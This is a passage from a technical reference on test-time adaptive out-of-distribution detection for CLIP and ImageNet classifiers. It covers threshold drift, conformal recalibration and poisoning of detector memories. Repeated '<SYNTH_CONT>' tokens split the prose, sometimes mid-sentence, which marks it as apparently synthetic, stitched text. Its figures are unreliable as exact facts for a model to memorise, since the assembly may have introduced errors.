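On an ImageNet stream without outliers, the system accepted and correctly classified 37.5% of images without added noise and 64.0% with it. Frozen CLIP correctly classified 47.7% with the same kind of cut-off and about 67% with no detector. When there are real outliers, adding noise slightly reduces the share of them rejected, from 91.7% to 88.7%.

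AdaND raised the harmonic mean on ImageNet from 64.8% to 73.1%. It used no word list, and its average FPR95 was 16.0%, compared with 25.4% for NegLabel. In batches of 128, it took 13% longer per image than frozen CLIP. Adding noise images made it worse at detecting near outliers. On NINCO, it rejected 78.0% of outliers without noise images but only 55.7% with them, compared with 71.9% for frozen CLIP. Random noise is so easy to recognise that the cut-off may separate noise from photographs, so that near outliers are accepted as in-distribution.

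### Estimating distributions instead of training

In *Dual Distribution Estimation for Zero-shot Noisy Test-Time Adaptation with VLMs*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that AdaND needs many inputs and doesn't use the information that test images provide about each class. Their method, DDE, replaces gradient descent with running estimates. It selects confident ID and OOD images using the NegLabel score and the same cut-offs as AdaNeg.

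For each class, DDE fits one Gaussian to the confident ID images that CLIP assigns to that class, and another to those for which the class is CLIP's second choice. The second Gaussian describes images that are easy to confuse with the class. The new class score is

$$\frac{\cos(z,r_k)}{\tau}+a\left(f_k^{\text{in}}(z)-0.5f_k^{\text{ex}}(z)\right)$$

where $z$ is the image feature, $r_k$ is the class's text feature, and $f_k^{\text{in}}$ and $f_k^{\text{ex}}$ measure how well the image fits the two Gaussians. The weight $a$ grows with the number of images, so that DDE relies on CLIP until its estimates are reliable. With the published settings, however, $a$ reaches its maximum after only 200 images, when at least 800 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes haven't appeared. Growth at a tenth of that rate gave almost the same result (77.7% against 78.0%), so it seems a safer choice.

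To detect outliers, DDE selects the 500 of NegLabel's 10,000 negative words that match suspected outliers much better than they match images confidently judged in-distribution. Using 1,000 words instead reduced the harmonic mean from 78.0% to 71.3%, and a team without labelled outliers would have difficulty tuning the number of words.

DDE's average harmonic mean on ImageNet was 76.8%, 3.7 points above AdaND's. Its lead over AdaND was larger on the two near-OOD collections, where DDE averaged 63.4%, compared with 48.2% for AdaND and 56.8% for frozen CLIP.

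Zhu and colleagues also report that DDE processes 545 images per second, against AdaND's 285. But multiplying each method's speed by its total running time gives about 60,000 test images for every method except AdaND, for which it gives about 113,000. At least one AdaND figure must therefore be wrong or come from a different test.

### Learning prompts for outliers

Ye, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *TTL*, train text prompts instead of a layer on top of the image features. TTL gives every ID class a second prompt, which starts as a copy of "a photo of a [class]". Training changes the vectors for "a photo of a" and leaves the class name, the original prompts and both encoders alone. The probability that an image is OOD is

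$$p(x)=\frac{\sum_k e^{z\cdot t_k^{\text{ood}}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{z\cdot t_k^{\text{id}}/\tau}+\sum_k e^{z\cdot t_k^{\text{ood}}/\tau}}$$

where $t_k^{\text{id}}$ and $t_k^{\text{ood}}$ are the text features of the original and learned prompts. At first the two are identical, so $p=0.5$ for every image. TTL then trains the new prompts on labels from MCM, giving the rarer label more weight so that the commoner one doesn't dominate.

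Some images that MCM labels OOD are actually ID, so TTL splits the suspected outliers into a confident and a doubtful group and adds a loss that raises $p$ for the confident group and lowers it for the doubtful one. After each batch of 64 images, it adds the learned text features to a store that keeps the 2,048 features least similar to the ID classes. The final score is the MCM score minus a small multiple of the image's highest similarity to any feature in the store.

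On ImageNet, TTL reduced FPR95 from 42.8% to 12.5%. FPR95 was 18.4% without the extra loss for doubtful images and 24.6% without the store. TTL needs gradients through the text encoder and takes 11.4 milliseconds per image, compared with 8.2 for MCM. Stopping training after 1,280 images reduced the time to 8.4 milliseconds per image and still gave an FPR95 of 14.2%.

Near outliers are again much harder to detect. The next table compares the methods on ImageNet, using results from the TTL and DDE papers. FA is a static detector whose prompts are trained on labelled ID images.

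| Method | Paper | FPR95, four usual collections | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | TTL | 42.8% | 84.2% | 69.2% |
| AdaND | TTL | 24.5% | 80.8% | 68.0% |
| TTL | TTL | 12.5% | 89.4% | 56.3% |
| TTL starting from FA | TTL | 5.9% | 56.5% | 83.3% |
| MCM | DDE | 42.7% | 79.0% | 60.1% |
| AdaND | DDE | 16.0% | 69.1% | 75.1% |
| DDE | DDE | 9.8% | 58.6% | 84.5% |

TTL makes near-OOD detection worse when it starts from MCM and much better when it starts from FA. Ye and colleagues attribute the drop to MCM separating near outliers too poorly to provide useful labels. The loss for doubtful images may contribute, because near outliers are likely to fall in the doubtful group, which TTL treats as ID. The two papers disagree by nine points on the near-OOD AUROC of MCM, which doesn't adapt, so small differences between their results mean little.

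### Whether learned prompts change the classifier

AdaND, DDE, TTL and TPT leave CLIP's weight file unchanged. But the class text features act as CLIP's last layer, so changing them changes the classifier.

| Method | What changes | Can the predicted class change? |
|---|---|---|
| AdaND | A separate linear layer | No |
| TTL | Prompts used only for the OOD score | No |
| TPT | Prompts for the ID classes | Yes |
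| DDE | Gaussians added to the class scores | Yes |

TTL therefore counts as a fixed-classifier method and TPT doesn't, although both learn prompts with frozen encoders. AdaND raises the share of ImageNet's ID images that the system accepts and classifies correctly from 53.4% to 62.2%. All of that gain comes from rejecting fewer ID images, although it can make the classifier look better.

DDE trains no weights and doesn't change the text features, but its Gaussians change some class predictions, raising accuracy on an ImageNet stream without outliers from 66.6% to 70.3%. As with AdaNeg, a team that needs stable predictions can take the class from CLIP's original scores and keep only DDE's word selection. In the test with SUN scenes, word selection alone had a harmonic mean of 70.5%, compared with 65.3% for frozen CLIP and 78.0% for the full DDE method.

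A classifier should therefore count as fixed only if the class text features and anything else that contributes to the class scores stay fixed too. An engineer can check this by running the same images before and after adaptation, with rejection switched off, and comparing the class scores.

### Choosing between a module and a memory

A memory is the better default because an engineer can delete a bad entry, and the memory can respond to a new kind of outlier after storing a few examples. AdaND, by contrast, starts using its detector only after about 1,100 images.

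A small linear module makes more sense if the team can't keep features for long and expects thousands of inputs, including a reasonable number of outliers. AdaND needs only 0.25 megabytes of extra storage and empties its queue after every training step. In Ye and colleagues' tests, it did about as well as OODD's store on ImageNet (an FPR95 of 24.5% against 23.6%) and far better on CIFAR-100 (21.0% against 74.2%). The team should first check that the static score separates the kinds of outlier it cares about, because the training labels come from that score.

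Modules that need gradients through the classifier or text encoder, such as GOODAT and TTL, are worth trying only if the simpler options fall short and the team has the necessary access. TTL with early stopping is the easiest of these to control, because an engineer can train the prompts briefly and then release a fixed version. A team with enough storage can also add a store of image features like OODD's to TTL, which reduced TTL's FPR95 on ImageNet from 12.5% to 9.2%.

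## Setting the threshold and testing the detector on a stream

All these methods change how the detector scores inputs, but engineers usually set the threshold before deployment, using scores from the unadapted detector. Once the scores change, that threshold may no longer accept 95% of ID inputs. Most published tests don't show this problem because researchers compute FPR95 with a threshold they choose afterwards from labelled data.

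### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Suppose ID scores are normally distributed with mean 5 and OOD scores with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The detector then adapts, and its stored outliers lower ID scores by 1 and OOD scores by 2.

| Detector | Threshold | ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adapting | 3.36 | 95% | 8.8% |
| After adapting, threshold recalculated with labels | 2.36 | 95% | 0.9% |
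| After adapting, original threshold | 3.36 | 74% | 0.04% |

A paper would report that FPR95 fell from 8.8% to 0.9%. The ranking did improve, but the deployed detector still uses the original threshold and now rejects 26% of ID inputs. Adaptation can also raise scores, for example when ID features added to a memory give new inputs closer neighbours. The detector then accepts more OOD inputs at the old threshold.

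Zhang and colleagues checked for this drift by scoring ID images again after AdaODD had adapted. On ImageNet with the loosest admission margin, between 92.7% and 93.9% of them passed the original threshold, depending on the OOD collection. In the worst case, wrong rejections rose by nearly half, from 5% to 7.3% of ID images, after a single pass through one collection.

The images used to set the threshold matter too. For their mixed streams, Zhang and colleagues set it on CIFAR-10's training images so that the test images stayed unseen. The features of training images usually cluster more tightly than those of new images, so this threshold was probably too strict, and it is safer to use held-out images.

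### Keeping ID acceptance at 95%

The simplest correction is to keep the features of, say, 1,000 held-out ID images outside the memory, regularly re-score them with the current detector, and set the threshold to the 50th-lowest score. With ResNet-50, the features take up about 8 megabytes, and re-scoring them requires no further passes through the network.

Conformal prediction, a family of methods that calibrate decisions on held-out examples, makes this precise. With $v$ held-out images $x_1,\dots,x_v$, the conformal p-value of a new input $x$ is

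$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:S(x_i)\le S(x)\}}{v+1}$$

The detector rejects $x$ if $p(x)\le 0.05$. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) explains that this rejects at most 5% of ID inputs on average over many possible held-out sets. The rate for a particular set may be higher. With 1,000 held-out images, the true rejection rate typically varies by about 0.7 percentage points either way, and with 100 images by about 2 points. The paper therefore uses a stricter cut-off that keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability. To be 95% sure of rejecting no more than 5% of ID inputs, an engineer with 1,000 images would use the 39th-lowest score instead of the 50th.

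The guarantee can still hold when the score changes, but according to *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025), the score must treat the held-out examples and the new input symmetrically. A detector that stores an input before scoring it, as AdaNeg does, breaks this condition because the input affects its own score, while the held-out images don't affect theirs. Scoring the input before storing it avoids this problem. The admission rule should also be kept separate from the recalibrated threshold. Otherwise, the held-out images influence what enters the memory, and the guarantee becomes approximate.

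Recalibration also assumes that current ID inputs resemble the held-out ones. If a camera lens becomes dirty, clean held-out images give the wrong threshold. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) handles changing data by learning over time how much weight to give each calibration example. To do the same, an image system would need a supply of recent inputs that someone had confirmed as ID.

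### What a memory stores when outliers are rare

Even a threshold that accepts exactly 95% of ID inputs can fill a memory meant for OOD features mostly with ID features. Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 25% receives 10,000 ID inputs and 100 OOD inputs. It rejects 500 ID inputs and 75 OOD inputs, so a memory that stored every rejected input would be 87% ID.

The next table gives the result for the same detector with other mixtures.

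| Share of all inputs that are OOD | Share of rejected inputs that are OOD |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |
| None | 0% |

Detecting more of the OOD inputs barely helps, because the detector would still reject 500 ID inputs. Even if it caught all 100 OOD inputs, they would make up only 17% of its rejections. The admission rule therefore has to be much stricter than the rejection threshold. For example, a rule that admitted 0.5% of ID inputs and half of the OOD inputs would store 50 of each.

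Without labels, an engineer can't tell which row of the table applies. Asking an expert to check 100 randomly chosen entries in the memory would give a fair estimate.

If an expert checks every rejection anyway, the detector can use the results to adjust its threshold. In *Online selective conformal inference* (2025), each wrong rejection moves the threshold by $\gamma(1-\alpha)$ to make rejection harder, and each correct one moves it by $\gamma\alpha$ to make rejection easier, where $\gamma$ is a step size and $\alpha$ is the tolerated share of wrong rejections. With $\alpha=0.1$, a wrong rejection moves the threshold nine times as far as a correct one, so the two balance when one rejection in ten is wrong. This would also keep a memory of rejected inputs about 90% OOD, provided there are enough detectable outliers. However, it doesn't limit how many outliers the detector misses.

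### Limiting missed outliers with expert labels

Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, limit the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts and let the share of rejected ID inputs vary. They have in mind uses such as brain scans, where an expert examines everything the detector rejects and a missed outlier is worse than an unnecessary referral. The engineer chooses a limit $\alpha$, such as 5%, and the system works as follows:

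1. The threshold starts above every possible score, so the detector rejects every input and an expert labels it ID or OOD.
2. Once the threshold has fallen, the expert still labels every rejected input, plus a random share $p$ of the accepted ones (20% in the experiments).
3. For each candidate threshold, the system estimates what share of OOD inputs would score above it. An outlier found among the accepted inputs counts $1/p$ times, because the expert checked only that share of them.
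4. The system adds a margin $\psi$ for sampling error and chooses the lowest threshold at which the estimate plus $\psi$ is no more than $\alpha$.

Suppose the threshold has stayed the same for a while, and the expert has found 90 outliers among the rejected inputs and two among the checked accepted ones. With $p=0.2$, those two represent an estimated ten accepted outliers, so the detector has probably accepted ten of about 100 outliers, or 10%. The published formula divides by the 92 outliers found, which gives 10.9%, while a follow-up described below divides by the weighted total of 100. Both estimates are above the 5% limit, so the threshold must rise.

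The margin is

$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac{3c}{N}\left[2\log\log\frac{3cN}{2}+\log\frac{2L}{\delta}\right]}$$

where $N$ is the number of outliers found, $L$ is the number of candidate thresholds and $\delta$ is the tolerated probability of failure. The factor $c$ is 1 while the expert labels everything, and grows as more of the outliers come from the random checks. An ordinary confidence interval wouldn't be enough, because the system recalculates after every input and would eventually hit an unlucky estimate. This margin holds for all candidate thresholds and all times together, with probability at least $1-\delta$. It also allows for the fact that earlier thresholds affect which inputs receive labels.

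The guarantee requires a fixed score and a fixed distribution of OOD inputs. It still holds if outliers become rarer or the ID inputs change, because the limit depends only on how OOD inputs score. But if ID and OOD scores overlap a lot, meeting the limit means rejecting many ID inputs. For example, if both are normal and their means are one standard deviation apart, a threshold that accepts 5% of OOD inputs accepts only 26% of ID inputs.

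Vishwakarma and colleagues measured how long the detector takes to accept its first inputs in a simulated stream with a 5% limit. The last column is that time multiplied by the OOD share.

| OOD share | Inputs before the detector accepts any | Outliers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,770 | 354 |
| 10% | 3,549 | 355 |
| 5% | 7,054 | 353 |
| 2.5% | 14,167 | 354 |

The system needs about 354 outliers, whatever share of the inputs they make up. If 1% of inputs are OOD, an expert would have to label about 35,000 inputs before the detector accepted one. The stream of 10,100 inputs above, with 100 outliers, would end long before that.

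These times also depend on using a smaller margin, with constants tuned by simulation, because the theoretical margin is very cautious. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, the theoretical margin would need roughly 17,000 outliers. A team therefore has to choose between a proven limit that needs more outliers than most teams could obtain and a practical one that held at 5% in the experiments with unchanging outliers.

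When a new kind of outlier appears, old labels distort the estimate, so Vishwakarma and colleagues use only the most recent outliers. They infer a change if the estimate minus $\psi$ exceeds $\alpha$. The cautious response is to discard the old labels and go back to rejecting everything. In a simulation, they detected the change sooner with a window of 5,000 outliers than with one of 10,000, but the smaller window's wider margin kept the threshold further from the best value.

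This guarantee requires a fixed score, but an adapting detector's score changes. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) extends the method to a score that learns from the expert's labels. An add-on two-layer network computes this score from the frozen classifier's features. *ASAT* retrains the network after every 100 new outliers at first and less often later.

The proof covers a version that sets the threshold using only labels collected after the current network was trained. The experiments use all the labels, including those the network learned from, which can make the detector look better than it is. A memory can cause the same problem, because a stored outlier is its own nearest neighbour when an engineer re-scores it. The engineer should set the threshold using only labelled outliers kept out of the memory.

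In tests with CIFAR-10 and 20% outliers, ASAT kept the share of accepted outliers below 5% as long as the type of outlier stayed the same. It eventually accepted over 40% more ID inputs than the fixed energy score with an adaptive threshold. When the outliers changed from Places365 scenes to CIFAR-100 images, ASAT at first exceeded the 5% limit by more than the fixed score did, because it had specialised in the old outliers. It then recovered and again accepted more ID inputs.

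### A test on mixed streams

Before deployment, an engineer can test the detector on labelled ID images and several OOD collections, hiding the labels from the detector. The threshold rule should be the one that will run in use. A reasonable set of tests would be:

1. Shuffle 10,000 ID inputs with enough outliers to make up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% of the stream.
2. Repeat the 10% stream with all ID inputs first, with all OOD inputs first, with one OOD collection after another, and with ID classes arriving in runs.
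3. Repeat it with the batch size the system will use, and with smaller and larger batches.

In each test, the engineer should record the shares of ID and OOD inputs that the detector accepted, using the threshold that applied when each input arrived, with separate figures for the first 1,000 inputs. After the test, the engineer should run the adapted detector on ID images that were not in the stream and were not used to set the threshold. FPR95 and AUROC are still useful for comparing how detectors rank inputs, but neither can be computed for a stream without OOD inputs.

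AdaODD's standard protocol streams only OOD inputs, so a detector that gradually learned to reject everything would score well. Mixing ID images into the stream would expose this failure. When Zhang and colleagues mixed in CIFAR-10 images, FPR95 changed very little, from 2.17% to 2.32% for house numbers and from 15.82% to 14.97% for textures. But if they used the full house-number test set, about 72% of that stream was OOD, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector performs when outliers are rare.

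*A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) varied the OOD share of each batch from 25% to 75% and found existing methods highly sensitive to it. The paper also considers batches containing only outliers. Low shares need testing too. DynProto's error rose more than tenfold when outliers became rare, and AdaND without added noise rejected many ID images in a stream with no outliers.

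When outliers are rare, a test needs many repetitions to measure their acceptance rate precisely. If 0.1% of inputs are outliers, a stream of 10,000 inputs contains only ten. Even with 100 outliers, a measured acceptance rate of 25% is consistent with a true rate from about 17% to 34%.

### The order of arrival

Zhang and colleagues also gave AdaODD four OOD collections in sequence without clearing its memory. FPR95 stayed at 2.17% for house numbers, which came first. It fell from 5.80% to 5.37% for LSUN, from 4.90% to 2.10% for iSUN, and from 15.82% to 3.83% for textures, which came last.

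OODD had the opposite pattern. Yang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-100 with three collections in three different orders. The figures are FPR95 in per cent.

| OOD collection | Without OODD | Arriving first | Arriving second | Arriving last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 51.75 | 8.12 | 17.76 | 18.68 |
| Textures | 53.56 | 35.33 | 42.40 | 45.42 |
| Places365 | 60.70 | 50.60 | 53.61 | 58.63 |

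OODD always helped, but less on collections that came later. A likely explanation, which neither paper tests, is that AdaODD's memory grows while OODD's is bounded. AdaODD keeps every outlier it admits, so outliers from earlier collections help it detect later ones, and it can still add new examples. In OODD's queue, early outliers can keep out later ones. Rerunning OODD with a longer queue, or one that replaces its oldest entries, would test this explanation.

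Part of AdaODD's improvement may also come from the threshold. As the memory fills with outliers, a threshold set beforehand may reject more ID inputs too. Zhang and colleagues give no ID acceptance rate for the sequential stream, so it's unclear how much of the drop to 3.83% came from rejecting more inputs overall, including ID ones.

Putting all the ID inputs first can make FPR95 misleading, even if researchers calculate the threshold afterwards. With this order, the detector scores every ID input before it has adapted to any outliers, and every OOD input during or after adaptation. In the invented example at the start of this section, this order would give an FPR95 of 0.04%, although the adapted detector's true FPR95 is 0.9%.

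This may partly explain the results in the next table, which gives the average FPR95 (%) on ImageNet for three CLIP-based methods. The figures for TINS and InterNeg come from Yang and colleagues, and those for the modality-gap method from Hu and colleagues.

| Method | ID first | OOD first | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TINS | 3.55 | 5.57 | 6.72 |
| InterNeg | 4.08 | 9.11 | 14.04 |
| Modality-gap method | 13.28 | 13.75 | 12.79 |

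A shuffled stream was the hardest order for TINS and InterNeg but the easiest for the modality-gap method. TINS and InterNeg may have done better when OOD inputs came first because a bank of negatives can then fill with real outliers before any ID image contaminates it. A result for one order therefore doesn't show how a method will perform in another.

Real streams also have runs of similar ID inputs. A road camera may record mostly trucks for an hour, then mostly cars. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) simulates this by dividing the stream into slots and spreading each class across them according to a Dirichlet distribution. A large value of the distribution's parameter $\xi$ spreads each class evenly, while a small value concentrates it in a few slots. The paper also builds batches with only a few classes. Such batches would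 be a good test for DynProto and AdaND because both divide recent scores into two groups and could mistake a difficult ID class for outliers.

### Batch size and the early period

Yang and colleagues used batches of 512 in all their OODD experiments. A camera that sends one image per second would take about eight and a half minutes to fill such a batch. If the system has to decide immediately, the published result may not apply, so the engineer should test the detector on single inputs. The difference between batch and single-input results could be large for methods that fit a model, such as a regression, to each batch.

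A detector's average error over a long stream can be low even if its error rate was high at the start. If it accepts 40% of outliers during its first 1,000 inputs and 10% during the next 19,000, the overall figure is 11.5%, assuming outliers arrive evenly. The same can happen when the kind of outlier changes partway through the stream. In their tests with changing outliers, Yamada and colleagues measured errors over the latest 50,000 inputs, which they describe as a more optimistic measure. Over that window, 2,000 inputs at 40% followed by 48,000 at 4% average only 5.4%. An engineer should therefore also report errors over much shorter windows.

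### ID inputs that have changed

The test should include ID images with realistic noise, blur or equipment changes, and report how many the detector accepts at the deployed threshold. AdaODD's test with noisy images, described earlier, does not report this number.

Hu and colleagues tested their method with three altered versions of ImageNet as the ID data. Average FPR95 was 21.0% for photographs chosen to fool classifiers, 10.7% for sketches, and 4.9% for artistic renditions, compared with 12.8% for ordinary ImageNet photographs. So the method can still separate altered ID images from outliers, given a suitable threshold. But FPR95 uses a new threshold for each version, and a detector whose threshold came from ordinary photographs might reject most of the sketches. That would be a fault only if the team wants the classifier to handle sketches.

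### Choosing settings without the test outliers

Zhang and colleagues considered 11 values of AdaODD's admission margin and 11 outlier weights, which makes 121 combinations, not counting choices for the number of neighbours. If a team picks the best of the 121 using the same outliers it reports results on, some of the apparent improvement will be due to luck.

With four OOD collections, an engineer can choose the settings on three, test on the fourth, and repeat until each collection has been the test set once. Similar collections, such as the scene collections SUN and Places365, should stay on the same side of each split, because tuning on one and testing on the other would reveal little about unfamiliar outliers. The engineer should also decide beforehand what fraction of ID inputs the detector must accept. On ImageNet, requiring 94% acceptance after adaptation would have ruled out AdaODD's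 best-performing margin for every OOD collection, and the next larger margin has nearly twice the FPR95.

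## Protecting the stored data from errors and attackers

Test inputs can change a detector's memory or add-on module even when the classifier is fixed, so anyone who can submit inputs can influence what the detector learns. Most published attacks are on systems that adapt the classifier itself, and only some of their results apply to methods that keep it fixed.

### Attacks on systems that update the classifier

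Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, tried to make a system misclassify images without altering them. They used ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with noise, blur and other corruptions. In each trial they picked one image and a wrong label for it, then added ten malicious images to its batch of 200. The system gave the image that wrong label in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials, depending on which of six adaptation methods it used. With five malicious images, the attack worked in 58% to 81% of trials.

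The attack works through the batch normalisation layers. The adaptation methods recalculate the averages in these layers from the current batch, so a few extreme images can shift the classifier's internal values for all the others. The attack succeeded most often against the method that recalculates the averages and changes nothing else. A classifier that keeps its saved averages doesn't have this weakness, so the 92% figure doesn't apply to fixed-classifier methods. But Wu and colleagues warn of similar risks wherever test inputs affect one another's results, and the test inputs to an adaptive detector affect one another's OOD scores.

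The attacker in these tests knew the current weights and could see the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, removed both advantages. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the earlier attack then raised the average error of seven methods only from 18.3% to 20.1%. Their own attacks, designed for these limits, raised it to about 36%. Under the worse of the two attacks, error rose from 19.7% to 73.9% for Tent, but only from 16.5% to 18.1% for CoTTA, which averages its weights slowly over time.

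They also added defences one at a time to a simple method that trains on its own predictions. The figures are error rates on genuine images. One attack uses inputs that make the classifier uncertain, and the other uses inputs that make it confidently wrong.

| Defences in use | Uncertain inputs | Confidently wrong inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.9% | 54.1% |
| Ignore uncertain inputs | 35.9% | 46.2% |
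| Also require similar predictions on altered copies | 20.1% | 24.0% |
| Also average the weights slowly | 19.8% | 20.2% |

A confidence filter helps much less against an attacker who expects one. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) also found this with two published filters. Malicious images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% afterwards. Memories that admit inputs by confidence, such as PROTON's, could have the same problem.

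MedBN replaces the average in each batch normalisation layer with the median. The average and median of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are both 3. If an attacker changes the 5 to 1,000, the average becomes 202 but the median is still 3. Park and colleagues prove that one malicious value can move an average arbitrarily far, while the median stays within the range of the genuine values as long as fewer than half of all the values are malicious. They report better robustness across seven adaptation methods and four kinds of attack. The proof doesn't cover MedBN's measure of spread, which still averages squared distances from the median and can be inflated by one extreme value. Using a median there too gave a strong defence but substantially reduced accuracy.

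### How wrong entries lead to more wrong entries

A memory can also deteriorate without an attacker. Suppose a share $\rho$ of its entries are wrong, and a share $a+b\rho$ of new entries will be wrong. Here $a$ is the error rate with a clean memory, and $b$ measures how strongly existing mistakes cause new ones. Balachandran shows that contamination settles at

$$\rho^*=\frac{a}{1-b}$$

if $b$ is below 1 and the result is at most 1. Otherwise wrong entries take over completely. With $a=0.05$, contamination settles at 5% if $b=0$ and at 25% if $b=0.8$.

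Balachandran measured $a$ and $b$ for a store of suspected outliers, using image, text and document features. The last column below follows from the formula.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | $a$ | $b$ | Predicted contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

The tested detector stores a fixed share of every batch, so when outliers are rare, nearly all the entries are wrong from the start and feedback hardly matters. If it stores 10% of its inputs and only 1% are OOD, at least nine in ten entries must be ID, however good the score is. Feedback matters more when outliers are common. When they make up 50% of the inputs, feedback turns an error rate of 2% into contamination of 20%.

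When outliers arrived in bursts and made up at most 10% of inputs, the store lowered AUROC by an average of 16.3 points compared with the same detector without it. The drop was 11.4 points in a repeat with new random seeds. A memory of suspected ID inputs lowered AUROC by only about three points. In a smaller test, AUROC fell by 8 points when the detector stored 5% of each batch and by 37 points when it stored half.

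These detectors are simplified versions of AdaODD and OODD, so the figures don't apply directly to the originals. The original OODD ranks entries only by their similarity to its unchanging ID dictionary, which should keep $b$ close to zero. AdaODD has a feedback loop, because its score for selecting new entries depends on the entries already stored, but it has no fixed quota, so $a$ may be lower. An engineer could estimate $a$ and $b$ for a real detector by running it on labelled streams and recording how many new entries are wrong as contamination rises.

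### How far false data can move a detector

Kloft and Laskov (2010) studied the theory of deliberate contamination before these detectors existed. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* considers a detector that stores the average of past inputs, accepts anything within a fixed radius of it, and updates the average with each accepted input. An attacker can gradually pull the average towards something the detector should reject by submitting inputs that it only just accepts.

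If the detector starts with $n$ inputs and keeps every input it receives, $i$ malicious inputs can move the average by at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii, because each new input counts for less than the one before. If it keeps only $n$ inputs by discarding old ones, they can move the average by $i/n$ radii. The table shows how many malicious inputs an attacker with full control of the stream would need when $n$ is 1,000.

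| Distance moved | Detector remembers everything | Detector keeps 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Half a radius | 649 | 500 |
| One radius | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| Two radii | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| Three radii | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Discarding old inputs makes a determined attack much easier, although a detector that keeps every input can't adapt to genuine changes. Discarding the stored input most similar to the new one should preserve variety, but it didn't prevent linear growth in simulations.

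Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic works much better. If a fraction $\nu$ of inputs is malicious, the expected movement of the fixed-size detector never exceeds

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

radii, however long the attack lasts, because genuine inputs keep pulling the average back. At 5% of traffic the limit is 0.053 radii, and at 20% it is 0.25. This assumes that the detector accepts every genuine input. Kloft and Laskov then drop that assumption and have the detector stop learning and reload a safe version if it rejects too many genuine inputs. With a limit of 0.5% on such rejections, an attacker with 5% of traffic can move the average by at most 0.058 radii.

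They tested the theory on real web traffic, where the outliers were attempts to break into a server. They calculated that an attacker would need to control at least 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type of break-in. In a simulation of the type with the 15.2% minimum, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

### What this means for three designs

These formulas don't apply exactly to the detectors in this reference, because most of the detectors don't compare an input with a single average. PROTON is the closest match. It averages up to 100 features per class and discards the oldest, but it admits images by confidence rather than distance, so one image could move the average beyond the formulas' limit.

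AdaODD keeps everything it stores, but it scores an input using only the nearest entries. In the earlier example with $\kappa=10$, the detector rejected an ordinary ID input once about 3% of its neighbours carried the outlier weight. With 1,000 neighbours, that is 28 entries in a memory of more than a million. The main danger is therefore that the detector could start rejecting one kind of valid input, such as scans from a particular machine, while its overall figures barely change. With the loosest admission margin, it would also store each wrongly rejected input as another outlier, which could spread the problem to similar inputs.

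OODD's queue is better protected against this because its entries have to look very unlike the training data. But useless inputs can still displace all the useful outliers, as with the frozen camera frame, and at one input per second they could fill the queue's 2,048 places in 34 minutes. Detection might then become worse than with plain nearest neighbours, because the detector would depend more on its permanent bank of low-confidence crops, which worsened detection when used alone. A first-in-first-out store is just as easy to fill, but it recovers once normal inputs return.

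A bad input can distort the formula that RTL's regression uses to score every other input, even though the regression has no individual entries to displace. Suppose the formula has one weight and no intercept, and 99 ID inputs all have a feature of 1 and a score of 0.9. The fitted weight is 0.9. Adding one input with a feature of 10 and a score of 0.1 lowers the weight to 0.45, which halves the score of every ID input. The added input has this much influence because the regression squares the features. Limiting features to a length of 1 would have kept the weight at 0.89.

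Limiting feature length is a precaution that takes little computation, but it discards length information that may help separate ID from OOD inputs. Like AdaODD, RTL becomes harder to shift as inputs accumulate, except in directions where genuine features hardly vary. Gradually discounting old inputs, as suggested earlier for changing conditions, would weaken this protection.

No published study appears to have attacked the original AdaODD, OODD or RTL directly. Balachandran came closest by testing the simplified store of outliers against an attack that moved each outlier's feature towards the nearest held-out ID feature. The store was already 91% ID before the attack and 93% afterwards, so the test shows little about deliberate contamination. It mainly shows that the static score can miss outliers altered in this way. A detector with a strict admission rule caught 61.5% of unaltered outliers,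 21.6% of those moved a quarter of the way, and 0.4% of those moved three quarters. The attack changed features directly, and changing real images to produce the same features may be harder.

### Controlling what enters the memory

The most direct way to break the feedback loop is to decide what to store using only a static score and a fixed set of held-out ID inputs. Balachandran's version, WARDEN, stores an input only if it looks more unusual than about 99.4% of the held-out ones, and it requires stronger evidence when few inputs in the batch look unusual. Contamination never exceeded 11.1% in the main tests. WARDEN's limit on wrong entries holds even if an attacker chooses every outlier, provided ID inputs still resemble the held-out ones.

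This safeguard limits what WARDEN can store. With the published settings (1,500 held-out inputs and batches of 64), at least nine inputs in a batch must look extreme before WARDEN can store any of them, so it would never learn from isolated outliers. The outliers it did store didn't increase the median share of outliers caught. WARDEN also caught 11 percentage points fewer outliers than the static score alone, because it split its allowance of wrong rejections between two tests. A team could use the same idea with a less demanding rule, but it should check that the memory improves detection.

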